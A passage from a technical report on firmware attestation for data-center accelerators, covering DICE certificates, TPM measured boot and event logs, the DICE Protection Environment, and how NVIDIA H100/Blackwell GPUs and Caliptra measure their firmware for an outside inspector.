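In explicit attestation, each layer writes the next layer's measurement into the certificate it signs. The verifier compares these measurements with reference values. It needs only the manufacturer's root key and the reference values for each release, instead of a separate key for each chip. The inspector with 10,000 GPUs and five releases would need one root key and five sets of hashes.

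The Trusted Computing Group defines DiceTcbInfo, a standard format for these measurements. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the components that a system's security depends on. DiceTcbInfo is an extension to an X.509 certificate, the type that websites use. All its fields are optional.

| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| `vendor`, `model`, `type` | Who produced the measurement, for which product, and what kind it is |
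| `layer`, `index` | Which boot layer it belongs to, and which copy if there are several of the same type |
| `fwids` | One or more hashes of the firmware or its settings, with the hash algorithm used |
| `version`, `svn` | The release's version and its security version number, a counter raised when a release fixes a security flaw |
| `flags`, `flagsMask` | Conditions such as debug or recovery mode, and which of those conditions the certificate reports on |
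| `vendorInfo` | Any other state that the vendor wants to report |
| `integrityRegisters` | Named lists of hashes, for example of boot events or later updates |

The format is still changing. The last field is in the July 2026 draft of version 1.3 but not in version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024). The group last updated the published specification in January 2026. It has released the draft for public review and tells designers not to base products on it yet.

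A `debug` flag of 0 normally means that debugging is off. But if `flagsMask` also has a 0 in that position, the certificate contains no information about debugging, and the verifier must ignore the flag. A verifier that reads only `flags` could accept a chip whose debug status was never reported. If the certificate omits `flagsMask`, every flag applies.

Explicit measurements are only as reliable as the layer that signed them. Suppose layer 0 is genuine but layers 1 and 2 are malicious. Layer 1 signs layer 2's certificate and can write the approved hash into it, but layer 0 measured layer 1 and put the real hash into layer 1's certificate. The verifier will find the problem if it checks the chain from the manufacturer's end and stops at the first unacceptable measurement, but will miss it if it checks only the last certificate.

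DICE certificates can support implicit and explicit attestation together, and the Trusted Computing Group requires the two to agree. Every variable input to a layer's CDI must appear in the evidence, and the CDI must change if and only if at least one field in the evidence changes. If a chip's certificate included debug mode but its CDI did not, the firmware would have the same private key with debugging on or off. An owner could turn debugging on, copy the key, and use it later with a certificate from a normal boot. If debug mode also changes the CDI, the copied key matches only a certificate showing that debugging was on.

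The written measurements also make revocation easier. An entry in a certificate revocation list can contain a DiceTcbInfo instead of a serial number, to revoke every certificate with matching measurements. One entry can therefore cover a flawed release on every chip that runs it. With implicit attestation alone, somebody would have to find and revoke each chip's key.

To judge explicit evidence, a verifier has to know how the maker computed each hash, because the same firmware file gives different hashes under SHA-256 and SHA-384. The hashes also differ if the chip includes a header that the reference value leaves out. The verifier can look up the right reference value by hash or by vendor, model, type and version.

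### Inputs other than code

Identical firmware can behave very differently depending on its settings. A chip that accepts development builds is less secure than one that doesn't, even if both currently run the same release. Pigweed's recipe therefore feeds five inputs into each derivation:

- **Code** is the hash of the firmware. For an image too large to hash at startup, the chip can use the top hash of a tree of hashes and check each piece as it loads.
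- **Configuration** covers other security-relevant settings, such as the open debug ports and where the firmware was loaded from. It may change from one boot to the next.
- **Authority** identifies the public key or keys that secure boot accepts. It should hardly ever change.
- **Mode** is a single byte with four values: not configured, normal, debug and recovery.
- **Hidden** inputs affect the keys but never appear in a certificate. A new owner could add a secret here, for example, to get keys that the previous owner's chip never had.

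Pigweed calls the result the attestation CDI. For the first layer, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CDI}_{\text{attest}} = \mathrm{KDF}(\mathrm{UDS},\ H(\text{code} \parallel \text{config} \parallel \text{authority} \parallel \text{mode} \parallel \text{hidden}))$$

and later layers use the previous attestation CDI in place of the UDS. (The full version also specifies an output length and a text label.)

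The inspector can use the authority input to tell whose signed firmware a GPU accepts, which the firmware hash does not reveal. Two GPUs might both run release B, while one of them also accepts firmware that the owner has signed. Because their authority inputs differ, their keys and certificates differ even though their code inputs match. The inspector can then reject the GPU that the owner could easily switch to other firmware.

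Hidden inputs are hard to reconcile with the Trusted Computing Group's rule that the evidence must include everything that contributed to a CDI. If a hidden input changes, the chip gets new keys while its certificates still list the same measurements. A verifier that checks the measurements will still accept the chip, but one that relies on a recorded key will not recognize it and cannot tell from the evidence why the key changed.

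### Sealing data to a firmware state

A chip can also seal data, which means encrypting it with derived secrets so that only the same chip in the same state can decrypt it. A GPU might seal a customer's key or a record of its usage before it loses power.

The attestation CDI is a poor choice for this, because any firmware update changes it and the chip would lose access to its own data. Pigweed's recipe has a second secret, the sealing CDI, which leaves out the code and configuration:

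$$\mathrm{CDI}_{\text{seal}} = \mathrm{KDF}(\mathrm{UDS},\ H(\text{authority} \parallel \text{mode} \parallel \text{hidden}))$$

The sealing secret survives updates but changes if the chip enters debug mode or trusts a different signing key. But every release signed by the same authority gets the same secret, which is a drawback. If release B seals a usage record and the owner goes back to release A, A can read the record and write a false one. According to Pigweed, sealing works well only with secure boot, since without it any firmware could receive the secret.

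An additional hardware function can prevent the older release from opening newer data. Before starting the firmware, the previous layer gives this function a secret seed and sets the firmware's version number as the maximum. Version 5 can then obtain the keys for versions 1 to 5 but not for version 6. After an update, version 6 can still read the older data. The chip re-encrypts that data with the version 6 key, and version 5 can no longer read it.

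### The code that DICE does not measure

The DICE measures the first firmware but is not itself measured. The Trusted Computing Group allows the DICE to be either permanent by the time the chip leaves the factory or updatable by the manufacturer through a secure process. Updating the DICE normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so the chip's keys and certificates look the same before and after. An attacker who abused the update process to install a false DICE could therefore have it measure approved firmware and then start something else, and the verifier would see nothing unusual.

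An updatable DICE suits an honest owner who trusts the chipmaker and wants the chipmaker to be able to fix mistakes. An inspector from a rival state would have more reason to insist on a permanent DICE, which outsiders can review once. It wouldn't need much space, as Pigweed advises hardware designers to reserve about 8 KB of ROM for it, not counting the cryptographic functions. All the firmware that runs after it can remain replaceable, because changing that firmware changes the chip's keys.

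Chips already in use may lack this hardware. For these, Pigweed allows a version in which early firmware reads a secret from lockable storage and carries out the DICE steps itself. Changes to that firmware, or to anything that runs before it, don't affect the CDIs. The chip therefore relies on secure boot to stop altered versions of this early code from running, and a verifier can't confirm from the CDIs that secure boot did so.

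A small DICE is also easier to check for errors. Ozga and colleagues link its simplicity to its popularity, which led to a formally proven implementation called DICE\*. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. For a DICE, the specification could require the code to compute the right CDI and to erase the UDS on every possible path, including rare ones that tests might miss. But a proof about code relies on assumptions about how the hardware behaves. If the lock on the UDS fails when someone lowers the chip's supply voltage at the right moment, the secret leaks even though the proof is correct. The chipmaker therefore has to test the lock on real chips, and a verifier needs separate evidence that a particular chip contains the verified code.

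## Recording the boot sequence in measurement registers

A chip can also report its firmware through TPM-style measured boot. Each boot stage measures the next and sends the result to a protected component, which adds it to a running hash and signs that hash on request. A firmware update changes the hash but not the signing key.

### Extending a register

A TPM keeps its running hashes in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each just large enough for one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM appends a new measurement to the current value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

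$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{old}} \parallel \text{measurement})$$

Registers normally start at zero. According to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*, the first 16 return to their starting value only if the whole TPM resets, so running firmware can add to the record but can't remove anything from it.

At startup, the root of trust extends a register with the first firmware's measurement before starting that firmware, and each later stage does the same for the next. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, describe the TPM as a passive chip that only responds to commands from software. It takes no measurements itself, so if a stage sends a false one, the TPM records it. Each stage's own measurement must therefore be recorded before that stage can measure anything else. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) formally proves that, under certain assumptions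 about the uncorrupted components, an adversary can defeat this kind of attestation only by corrupting something difficult to corrupt.

The toy function from the previous section, $f(a, b) = (31a + 17b) \bmod 997$, can stand in for the hash. Now $a$ is the register's old value, which starts at 0, and $b$ is the new measurement.

| Measurements, in order | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
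| 45, 200 | 765 | 196 |
| 46, 200 | 782 | 723 |
| 200, 45 | 409 | 483 |

The final value depends on every measurement and their order, but not on the chip, because no chip secret goes into it. Every chip that loads 45 and then 200 ends at 196, whereas the two chips with this firmware in the DICE example had different secrets, 753 and 717. A chip maker can so publish one expected register value for all its chips. Anyone can calculate that value, so a reported value is evidence of what a chip loaded only if the TPM has signed it.

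The toy function also shows why the hash has to be hard to invert. Altered firmware with the measurement 46 leaves the register at 782. If that firmware then extends the register with 169, the result is 196, the same as for the approved firmware. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value. The older TPM 1.2 supports only SHA-1, for which researchers have found ways to produce two inputs with the same hash. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), an Internet Engineering Task Force guide for equipment such as routers, therefore recommends TPM 2.0.

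### The event log

One register can combine dozens or even thousands of measurements, and nobody can work backwards from the final hash to find them. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log that lists each measurement and what it belongs to. The log is in ordinary memory and has no signature.

A verifier checks the log by replaying it. The verifier starts from the register's initial value, extends it with each logged measurement, and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. If replaying a log that contains 45 and 200 produces 196, and the signed value is also 196, the logged measurements are the ones the TPM received.

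Replay checks the hashes, but not necessarily the descriptions beside them. An owner could relabel an entry without affecting the result, so a verifier shouldn't rely on a description unless it can hash the described data and get the recorded measurement. Microsoft also mentions purely informational entries, which replay can't confirm because they don't extend any register.

According to Fedorkow and colleagues, a TPM has between 8 and 24 registers, so that an update to one kind of component doesn't change the values for the others. By convention, most even-numbered registers on a PC or server hold measurements of code, and the odd-numbered ones hold measurements of the matching configuration. PCR 0 starts with the earliest firmware, and PCR 7 covers the secure boot policy, including the keys that secure boot accepts.

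PCR 2 covers code from add-in cards, which could include a GPU, but only the code that the server's main processor runs to set up the card. The GPU's internal processors run other firmware that the server's TPM doesn't normally measure. Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* describes graphics accelerators and other components inside a server as independent computers, often with their own roots of trust. A good report from the server's TPM therefore doesn't establish which firmware the GPU is running.

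### The signed quote

To get a report, the verifier sends a fresh nonce and specifies the registers it wants. The TPM produces a quote, a signed structure that covers the register values and the nonce. It signs with an attestation key that never leaves the TPM. The device returns the quote with its event log, and the verifier goes through these checks:

1. The signature is valid, and the attestation key's certificate belongs to the expected device.
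2. The nonce matches, and the answer arrived within the time allowed.
3. The log replays to the signed register values.
4. The measurements in the log match reference values or are otherwise acceptable under the verifier's policy.

If a register already has a known good value, the verifier can skip the log for that register.

Suppose an owner runs the altered firmware from the second row of the table, so the register holds 723, but wants an inspector to believe it holds 196. Editing the number in the quote breaks the signature. A false log with 45 and 200 replays to 196, which doesn't match the signed 723. An honest log replays correctly but reveals the unapproved measurement 46. A quote saved from an earlier boot with the approved firmware has the wrong nonce.

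The owner could also pass the inspector's nonce to another machine that runs approved firmware and return that machine's quote. Fedorkow and colleagues guard against this by putting the same serial number in the certificates for the device's identity key and its attestation key. The inspector first uses the identity key to confirm which device is connected, then checks that the quote came from the same device. The two keys need to be separate because an identity key signs whatever challenge a verifier sends, so malicious software could use it to sign a forged quote. A TPM uses a properly restricted attestation key only to sign quotes it has produced itself.

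Ozga and colleagues measured 209 milliseconds for a quote from a hardware TPM and 9 milliseconds to extend a register. The delay for a quote makes little difference to an inspector who checks a GPU once a day.

### Registers compared with DICE keys

A TPM's attestation key survives firmware updates, so a verifier can keep using the same certificate, whereas DICE keys that change with an update need new certificates. A TPM can also come close to implicit attestation by creating a key that works only while certain registers hold chosen values. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption ties its key to registers this way, so the TPM won't release the key if malware changes the boot firmware.

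DICE needs less hardware than a TPM, although a TPM isn't expensive by a PC's standards. Osborn and Challener report that the Trusted Computing Group aimed for the TPM to add no more than $1 to the cost of a PC, and Mattoon (2023) reports in *DICE DPE* that over a billion devices had a TPM by 2023. For a data-center GPU, the price of a TPM hardly matters compared with whether an owner can reach the wires between the TPM and the GPU.

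Measured boot usually gives the verifier more detail than DICE. Its log can contain every driver, setting and boot attempt, while a DICE certificate chain typically has one set of measurements for each layer. An inspector who only wants to know whether a GPU runs release A or B doesn't need thousands of log entries, and must decide how to handle each unfamiliar one.

Neither scheme hides the chip's identity by default. A TPM's fixed key lets anyone who receives its reports recognize the device, and DICE certificates lead back to a fixed identity key. An owner who wants to be anonymous can use a privacy CA, which certifies that an attestation key belongs to a genuine device without revealing which one. However, an inspector who counts GPUs needs to identify each one. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a list of installed versions helps attackers find known vulnerabilities, so the owner may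 still have good reason to keep the reports confidential.

For security, a TPM and DICE differ most in what happens after an attacker takes over an early layer. In the table, the TPM is on a separate chip and the DICE firmware handles its own secrets.

| What the attacker controls | Measured boot with a TPM | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| A replaced layer 0 | Can falsify all later measurements, but can't remove its own | The same |
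| An approved layer 0 with an exploitable bug | Can falsify later measurements while in control of the machine | The same, and can copy the layer's secret to sign false reports elsewhere |
| The root of trust | Can falsify every measurement | The same, and can copy the UDS |
| The TPM's reset line | Can clear the registers and enter the approved measurements | No equivalent |

In the second row, the TPM is clearly better. The attacker can make it sign a false record but can't extract the attestation key, whereas a copied DICE secret stays usable after the owner has repaired the chip.

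The last row favors DICE, especially if the owner is the adversary. An owner with physical access to the server could reset a separate TPM without restarting the main processor, then send it the values 45 and 200. The TPM would sign 196, and the quote would be valid. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require that nobody can reset the registers without also rerunning the root of trust. They also warn that a verifier may be unable to detect that a genuine TPM has been moved into a counterfeit device. Putting the registers and the root of trust on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator makes both attacks much harder.

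### Combining the two

A designer can use DICE for the first few layers, which run in a fixed order, and registers for the many events that follow. The firmware that maintains the registers gets its signing key through DICE. If an attacker replaces that firmware, the replacement gets a different key and a certificate whose measurement doesn't match the expected one.

*Establishing trust in an updatable fTPM using remote attestation*, a master's thesis (Korb, 2023), applies this to firmware TPMs. A firmware TPM is a program that does a TPM's job without a dedicated chip, so any firmware that runs before it could tamper with it. In Korb's design, DICE measures the first firmware, each stage measures the next, up to the firmware TPM, and the verifier receives all the measurements. The verifier has to trust only the maker of the DICE hardware in advance. The design also ties the firmware TPM's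 stored data to its identity, so an altered or older version can't read that data.

The two schemes can also cover different parts of one machine. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a server that uses a TPM to manage the operating system's secrets and DICE to validate the firmware in its disk or network controllers.

### Keeping DICE secrets behind an interface

The DICE Protection Environment (DPE) gives CDIs and private keys some of the protection that a TPM gives its own keys. Firmware gets only a handle, a temporary reference that it can use to request operations. The 2024 public-review draft, Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment* (2024), includes an example with two pieces of firmware:

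1. The permanent boot code sets up the DPE with the UDS and sends it the hash of firmware 1. The DPE derives the secret and returns a handle.
2. The boot code starts firmware 1 and gives it the handle.
3. Firmware 1 sends the handle back with the hash of firmware 2. The DPE derives the next secret, cancels the old handle and returns a new one for firmware 2.
4. Firmware 2 uses its handle to request a certificate chain and a signature over the verifier's challenge.

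Each handle works only once, and every command that uses one returns a replacement if the firmware needs it. In the previous section's example, the altered layer 1 found layer 0's secret, 590, in memory. With a DPE, it would find only an expired handle. If layer 0 asks to keep its access, though, it has to protect the replacement handle from the next layer.

The DPE can also simulate other firmware by computing the public keys that a chip would have with a different release, but it blocks use of the matching private keys. An owner could seal data for the next release before installing it. An inspector who relies on implicit attestation could collect the new public keys without restarting every GPU.

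The draft acknowledges that a DPE doesn't make up for every firmware bug. Compromised firmware can't copy its CDI, but it can still request signatures while it holds a valid handle, and it can submit a false hash for the next layer. The draft also doesn't specify how strongly the DPE must be isolated. A DPE might be a separate microcontroller or part of an operating system's kernel, and an inspector would have to know which, because an owner with administrator rights could replace the kernel.

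Several projects are adopting the DPE. The Trusted Computing Group named Caliptra as an existing user in its 2025 announcement. Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source firmware project, is still developing a DPE service, according to its *DICE Protection Environment* documentation.

### Common faults and how they look

A measured boot report can have a valid signature and the right nonce and still be misleading or useless.

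| Fault | Does the log replay? | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured a component | Yes | A missing entry, or nothing unusual if the reference values omit it too |
| The log has a wrong entry | No | A mismatch that could come from any entry for that register |
| A setting changes at each boot | Yes | A new final value each time, though most log entries stay the same |

**A missing measurement** is the most dangerous of these faults because attestation may not reveal it. If layer 0 never measures layer 1, the toy register stays at 765 whatever layer 1 contains. If the approved release has the same gap, the reference value is also 765, so the report matches it. Only someone who studies the design or the code will notice the gap.

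The fault is easier to find if the approved release does measure the component. When a log ends too early, 3mdeb (2020), a firmware company, advises checking the last module in it, because that module should have measured the next one. If somebody deliberately removed the measuring step, the altered module has a different hash, which the stage before it has already recorded. systemd, which starts most Linux systems, relies on this principle. According to its documentation, if an operating system doesn't extend its register correctly, the change is visible in other registers.

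A log that doesn't replay to the signed value may come from tampering or an ordinary bug. If the log contains 45 and 201, it replays to 213 instead of the signed 196. The verifier can't tell which entry is wrong, so it can't trust any of them.

*Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (mjg59, 2023) describes a case involving Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks and measures the firmware before it starts. Boot Guard had sent a measurement to PCR 7 before the firmware was running. The firmware had to recalculate that measurement for the log and got a different value, so nobody could use the log to confirm that secure boot was on. The blogger connected a logic analyzer to the circuit board, recorded the commands going to the TPM, and found the measurement Boot Guard had sent. Once the log contained that value, replaying the log gave the value in PCR 7. A remote verifier can't record the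 TPM commands this way and should reject the report, even though the cause may be harmless.

Measuring a setting that changes at each boot makes the final value unpredictable. Suppose the firmware also measures a boot counter. After 45 and 200, a counter of 1 gives a final value of 111, and a counter of 2 gives 128. Loading components in a varying order causes the same problem.

Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) calls such measurements "fragile" and recommends checking the log entries instead of the final value. The verifier replays the log, confirms the firmware hashes and ignores the counter. The designer can also give the counter its own register, so the firmware's register stays the same. If a DICE chip included the counter in a CDI, that layer's keys would change at every boot, and a verifier that had recorded one of those keys would reject the chip at its next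 boot.

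## How accelerators measure their own firmware

NVIDIA's H100 GPU seems to combine DICE with measured boot. It derives its signing key partly from early firmware, as DICE does, and records other firmware in registers, as a TPM does. Anyone who relies on its reports needs to know which firmware affects the key. Changing the early firmware gives the GPU a new key, which a verifier can notice without reading any measurements. A change to the rest of the firmware can leave the key the same and show up only as a different entry in the signed report.

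NVIDIA has published parts of the design in white papers and forum answers, and the open-source Linux drivers show how the boot looks from the host. Gu and colleagues worked out more by modifying NVIDIA's driver to log its exchanges with an H100 and by extracting the GPU's reports and certificates. They couldn't observe the processors inside the GPU directly, so they partly inferred what happens there.

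### The boot sequence of an H100

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Its boot appears to go like this:

1. On boards that have one, an external root of trust starts first. This is a separate chip, Microchip's CEC1736, that controls the board's flash memory. It checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) and loads it.
2. The FSP, which starts from permanent ROM inside the GPU, checks the same firmware again.
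3. The host's driver waits for the FSP to finish. It then sends the FSP the address, in the host's memory, of the next piece of firmware, called the FMC. The message also contains the FMC's SHA-384 hash, its signature and a public key.
4. The FSP checks the signature, and the boot ROM of the GPU System Processor (GSP) then starts the FMC.
5. The FMC checks and starts the resource manager, the firmware with which the GSP manages the GPU.
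6. The GSP checks and starts SEC2, the engine that verifies and decrypts data sent to the GPU in confidential computing mode.

An NVIDIA engineer gave the overall order of the steps in a forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, and the Linux kernel documentation describes steps 3 to 5. Step 6 is the least certain because Gu and colleagues couldn't find out how the GSP checks SEC2's firmware or where that firmware comes from. They assume that NVIDIA signs it and the GSP verifies the signature, as at the other stages.

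Even what FMC stands for is unclear. Gu and colleagues read it as "first mutable code", the DICE term, but the kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", after NVIDIA's Falcon family of internal processors.

The public key in step 3 comes from the driver, which the owner controls. An owner could sign altered firmware with their own key and send the matching public key, and the signature would be valid. The FSP must therefore also compare the key with something the owner can't change, such as a hash in its ROM or fuses. The kernel documentation doesn't mention this comparison, but NVIDIA's security claims depend on it. The company's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that NVIDIA wrote and signed all the firmware that runs on the GPU and that the GPU verifies it before running it.

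In Ampere, the generation before Hopper, SEC2 started first and loaded the GSP's firmware, and the driver had to extract code from the card's flash and coordinate several stages. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in loading the GSP's firmware on Hopper and later GPUs. This is compatible with step 6, where the GSP starts SEC2 afterwards.

Checking the FSP's firmware twice is useful because the external chip is easier to deceive. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can get around a separate root-of-trust chip, for example by inserting a device into the wires to the flash memory. The device could show the external chip an approved image and give the GPU a different one. On an H100, the FSP's ROM would still reject the second image unless NVIDIA had signed it, so an older signed release might get through if the FSP still accepts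 it.

The external chip also reports on itself and the contents of the flash, and the server's management controller can collect these reports without involving the host's operating system. In the attack just described, the chip's report would list the approved image, so an inspector needs the GPU's own report to find out what the GPU loaded.

### Firmware in flash and firmware from the driver

The card's flash holds the VBIOS, the GPU's counterpart to a PC's boot firmware. The FMC and the resource manager come with the driver and are ordinary files on the host's disk, so an inspector who removes a card and reads its flash will not find the firmware that manages the GPU. The owner can change that firmware by installing another driver release and resetting the card, without writing anything to flash.

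NVIDIA calls the measurements of this firmware "driver" measurements, which is misleading because its attestation doesn't check the kernel driver itself. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver. The reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

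A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine can close this gap by having the CPU attest the virtual machine's contents, including the driver. If the owner runs an ordinary server, the inspector would need a separate measurement of the driver from the server's TPM or a similar source.

The GPU also measures some of its hardware configuration, so a legitimate hardware change can look like tampering to an inspector. NVIDIA's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* describes a repair procedure for Hopper GPUs that permanently disables a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change. Drivers older than r550.127.05 don't accept the new values, so attestation fails.

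Other settings can change without an update to fuses or firmware. The kernel documentation calls them "knobs", and they include confidential computing mode, memory error correction and the configuration of NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Each knob has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value for later ones. Measuring every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA selects the registers that matter most to confidential computing. The report shows whether the GPU is in a developer mode that leaves its performance counters readable. But a regulator who cared about a setting unrelated to confidentiality would have to ask NVIDIA whether the report covers it.

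### What the attestation key depends on

Gu and colleagues concluded that the H100 derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of certain firmware. In NVIDIA's own, less specific description, Nertney writes that the GPU generates the key deterministically at each full chip reset and that the device identity key signs a certificate for it. That description fits DICE, but it would also fit a key derived from the fused secret alone.

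A second clue is that NVIDIA lists a verifier check comparing the FWID in the attestation certificate with the attestation report. FWID is the Trusted Computing Group's abbreviation for a firmware identifier, normally a hash. The H100's certificate therefore identifies some firmware that the report also identifies. A mismatch could mean that somebody paired a report with a certificate from a different firmware state. The check alone doesn't confirm that the key depends on that firmware, since a certificate could list a hash that wasn't used to derive the key.

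The FMC is the most likely firmware input to the key. It is the first replaceable code to run on the GSP, and in DICE the first replaceable code gets a secret based on its own measurement. The resource manager loads later and probably doesn't affect the key, but the GPU can report it through its measurement registers. The engineer in the forum thread on the root of trust describes these as hardware registers that can be extended, like a TPM's. The H100 has room for 64 measurements.

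In the table below, "probably" marks an inference.

| Component | Where the GPU gets it | Does it change the attestation key? | Is it in the signed report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | Fuses | Yes | No |
| VBIOS | Flash | Unknown | Yes |
| FMC | Driver | Probably | Yes |
| Resource manager | Driver | Probably not | Yes |
| SEC2 firmware | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| Hardware configuration | Fuses and registers | Unknown | Partly |
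| Kernel driver | Stays on the host | No | No |

Anyone with an H100 could test the uncertain entries by starting the GPU with two driver releases that have different FMCs and comparing the public keys in the two attestation certificates. If the keys differ, the FMC is probably an input. A second test could keep the FMC the same and change only the resource manager, but this might require combining firmware from two releases, which may not work together.

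### One layer or two

NVIDIA documents its use of DICE much more openly for the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card creates two certificates at each boot. The first contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable code. The second contains a hash of the runtime firmware and certifies the key that signs the card's measurements. The H100 creates only one such certificate, for its attestation key.

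The toy function from the earlier sections, $f(a, b) = (31a + 17b) \bmod 997$, shows the difference. Suppose a chip has the secret 123, an FMC with the measurement 45, and main firmware with the measurement 200. In the one-layer design, the signing key comes from $f(123, 45) = 590$, and the main firmware's measurement goes into a register that starts at 0. In the two-layer design, the signing key comes from $f(590, 200) = 753$.

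| Case | One layer: key secret | One layer: register | Two layers: key secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original firmware | 590 | 409 | 753 |
| Main firmware changed to 300 | 590 | 115 | 459 |
| FMC changed to 46 | 607 | 409 | 283 |

If the H100 works as the evidence suggests, it follows the one-layer design. An inspector who recorded its attestation key would notice a new FMC but not a new resource manager, and so couldn't rely on implicit attestation for the firmware that manages the GPU. The inspector would have to compare the register values in the attestation report with reference values.

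The one-layer design also makes the FMC more sensitive. An attacker who exploits a bug in an approved FMC can make it record a false hash for the resource manager without changing the attestation key. They could do this in the two-layer design too, because the first layer computes the second layer's measurement. Updating the FMC changes the key in both designs, but updating only the resource manager wouldn't lock out someone who had copied the H100's attestation key.

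NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network adapter puts the first FWID in a certificate, and NVIDIA specifies that one of the signed measurements should contain the same value. The GPU's FWID check probably compares the same two values. BlueField-3 follows an early draft of the Trusted Computing Group's rules and stores the FWID under an identification number that the group's registry reserves for DiceTcbInfo, the measurement format described earlier. This could confuse a verifier written from the public standards.

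### Which processor signs the report

Sources disagree on which processor produces the H100's attestation report. Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers attributed attestation to the FSP in a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's conference. In NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 produces the report and is the only engine that can read the device identity key. The forum engineer says the GSP produces the report, with one isolated partition handling the messages and another signing them.

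Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the function from one engine to another as the architecture evolved. They say the move doesn't affect security because the customer trusts both the FSP and SEC2. That is true for a customer who trusts all of NVIDIA's firmware equally, but the move matters more when assessing how well the GPU follows DICE, which requires the hardware to lock the permanent secret before any replaceable firmware runs. If SEC2's firmware is replaceable and can read the GPU's permanent identity key, a bug in it could expose the key and let an attacker sign attestation certificates for any firmware.

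NVIDIA says its Blackwell GPUs never expose their fused private signing keys to software, firmware or the host. If so, firmware can't copy a key and can only request signatures from the hardware, although a compromised firmware stage might still request a signature it shouldn't have.

If the forum answer is correct, partitioning would also limit the damage from a bug in the resource manager. That firmware constantly receives commands from the host, so an attacker has many chances to send it something it handles badly. With the signing key in a separate partition, taking over the resource manager wouldn't be enough to forge a report. The report's security would depend on how well the GSP keeps the partitions apart, and outsiders don't have the source code to check that.

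### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Blackwell GPUs boot in the same order as Hopper GPUs, from the FSP to the FMC to the resource manager, according to the kernel documentation. NVIDIA's advertised changes mostly concern the connections between chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted. A Blackwell GPU can also encrypt its link to the CPU in hardware if the CPU supports the same standards. These features protect customers' data in transit, but don't by themselves add any firmware to the attestation key.

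NVIDIA's documentation is partly out of date. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list confidential computing on a single Blackwell B200 as generally available, but the company's list of attestation results still describes the architecture check as passing only for Ampere and Hopper. A custom verifier written from that list could reject genuine Blackwell GPUs.

In larger systems, more of the evidence comes from outside the GPU. NVIDIA's switch trays have an external root-of-trust chip for each type of component they attest, such as the management controller, the CPU's boot firmware or the NVLink switches. According to NVIDIA, each chip reports measurements of itself and the component it protects, and its certificate chain follows the DICE standards. But the chip's DICE key presumably reflects the chip's own firmware, and the protected component's firmware appears only as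 a measurement.

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, from the generation after Blackwell, combines dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches. The program of CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists a June talk by NVIDIA on attesting such a rack as one trusted system. The program also mentions out-of-band attestation, which collects evidence over the management network. This could suit an inspector better than requesting a report from the host's driver, because it wouldn't depend on the owner's operating system. But the owner usually controls the management network too, and could still block the request.

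### Caliptra's firmware layers

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, the open-source root of trust whose factory setup was described earlier. Caliptra is part of the chip, which makes it much harder to bypass than an external controller. CHIPS Alliance expects chipmakers to use the published circuit design and firmware without modification.

Caliptra has its own small processor and starts as follows:

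1. The ROM derives the chip's two identities, IDevID and LDevID, from its permanent secrets.
2. It loads Caliptra's firmware, checks the signatures and measures the first mutable code.
3. It extends a register with that measurement, the chip's lifecycle and debug state, and hashes of the public keys that secure boot accepts.
4. It derives a new secret from the LDevID secret and the register's value, creates a key pair from it, and certifies the public key with the LDevID key.
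5. The first mutable code measures the runtime firmware and does the same for it.
6. The runtime firmware starts and provides signing and other services to the rest of the chip.

Without a text label that also goes into the calculation, step 4 looks like this:

$$\mathrm{CDI}_{\mathrm{FMC}} = \mathrm{HMAC}(\mathrm{CDI}_{\mathrm{LDevID}},\ \mathrm{PCR}_0)$$

Caliptra uses a TPM-style register as an input to DICE. The register covers the debug state as well as the code, so turning on debugging changes the keys even if the firmware stays the same. Caliptra derives two "alias" keys this way, one for the first mutable code and one for the runtime. A change to either piece of firmware changes the runtime key, as in BlueField-3.

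Caliptra can update its runtime firmware without a full restart, so it keeps some of its 32 measurement registers in pairs. One register in each pair describes the current firmware and starts over after an update. The other, called a "journey" register, keeps accumulating measurements until the next cold boot. If an owner ran an old release overnight and switched to the approved one before an inspection without powering down, the current register would match the reference value, but the journey register would still include the old release's measurements.

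### Measurements from the host chip

The firmware that an inspector cares about most, such as a GPU's equivalent of NVIDIA's resource manager, runs outside Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance requires the host chip to measure the code and configuration it boots and send the resulting hashes to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. Caliptra doesn't observe that code running, so if the component that computes a hash reports a false one, Caliptra will sign it.

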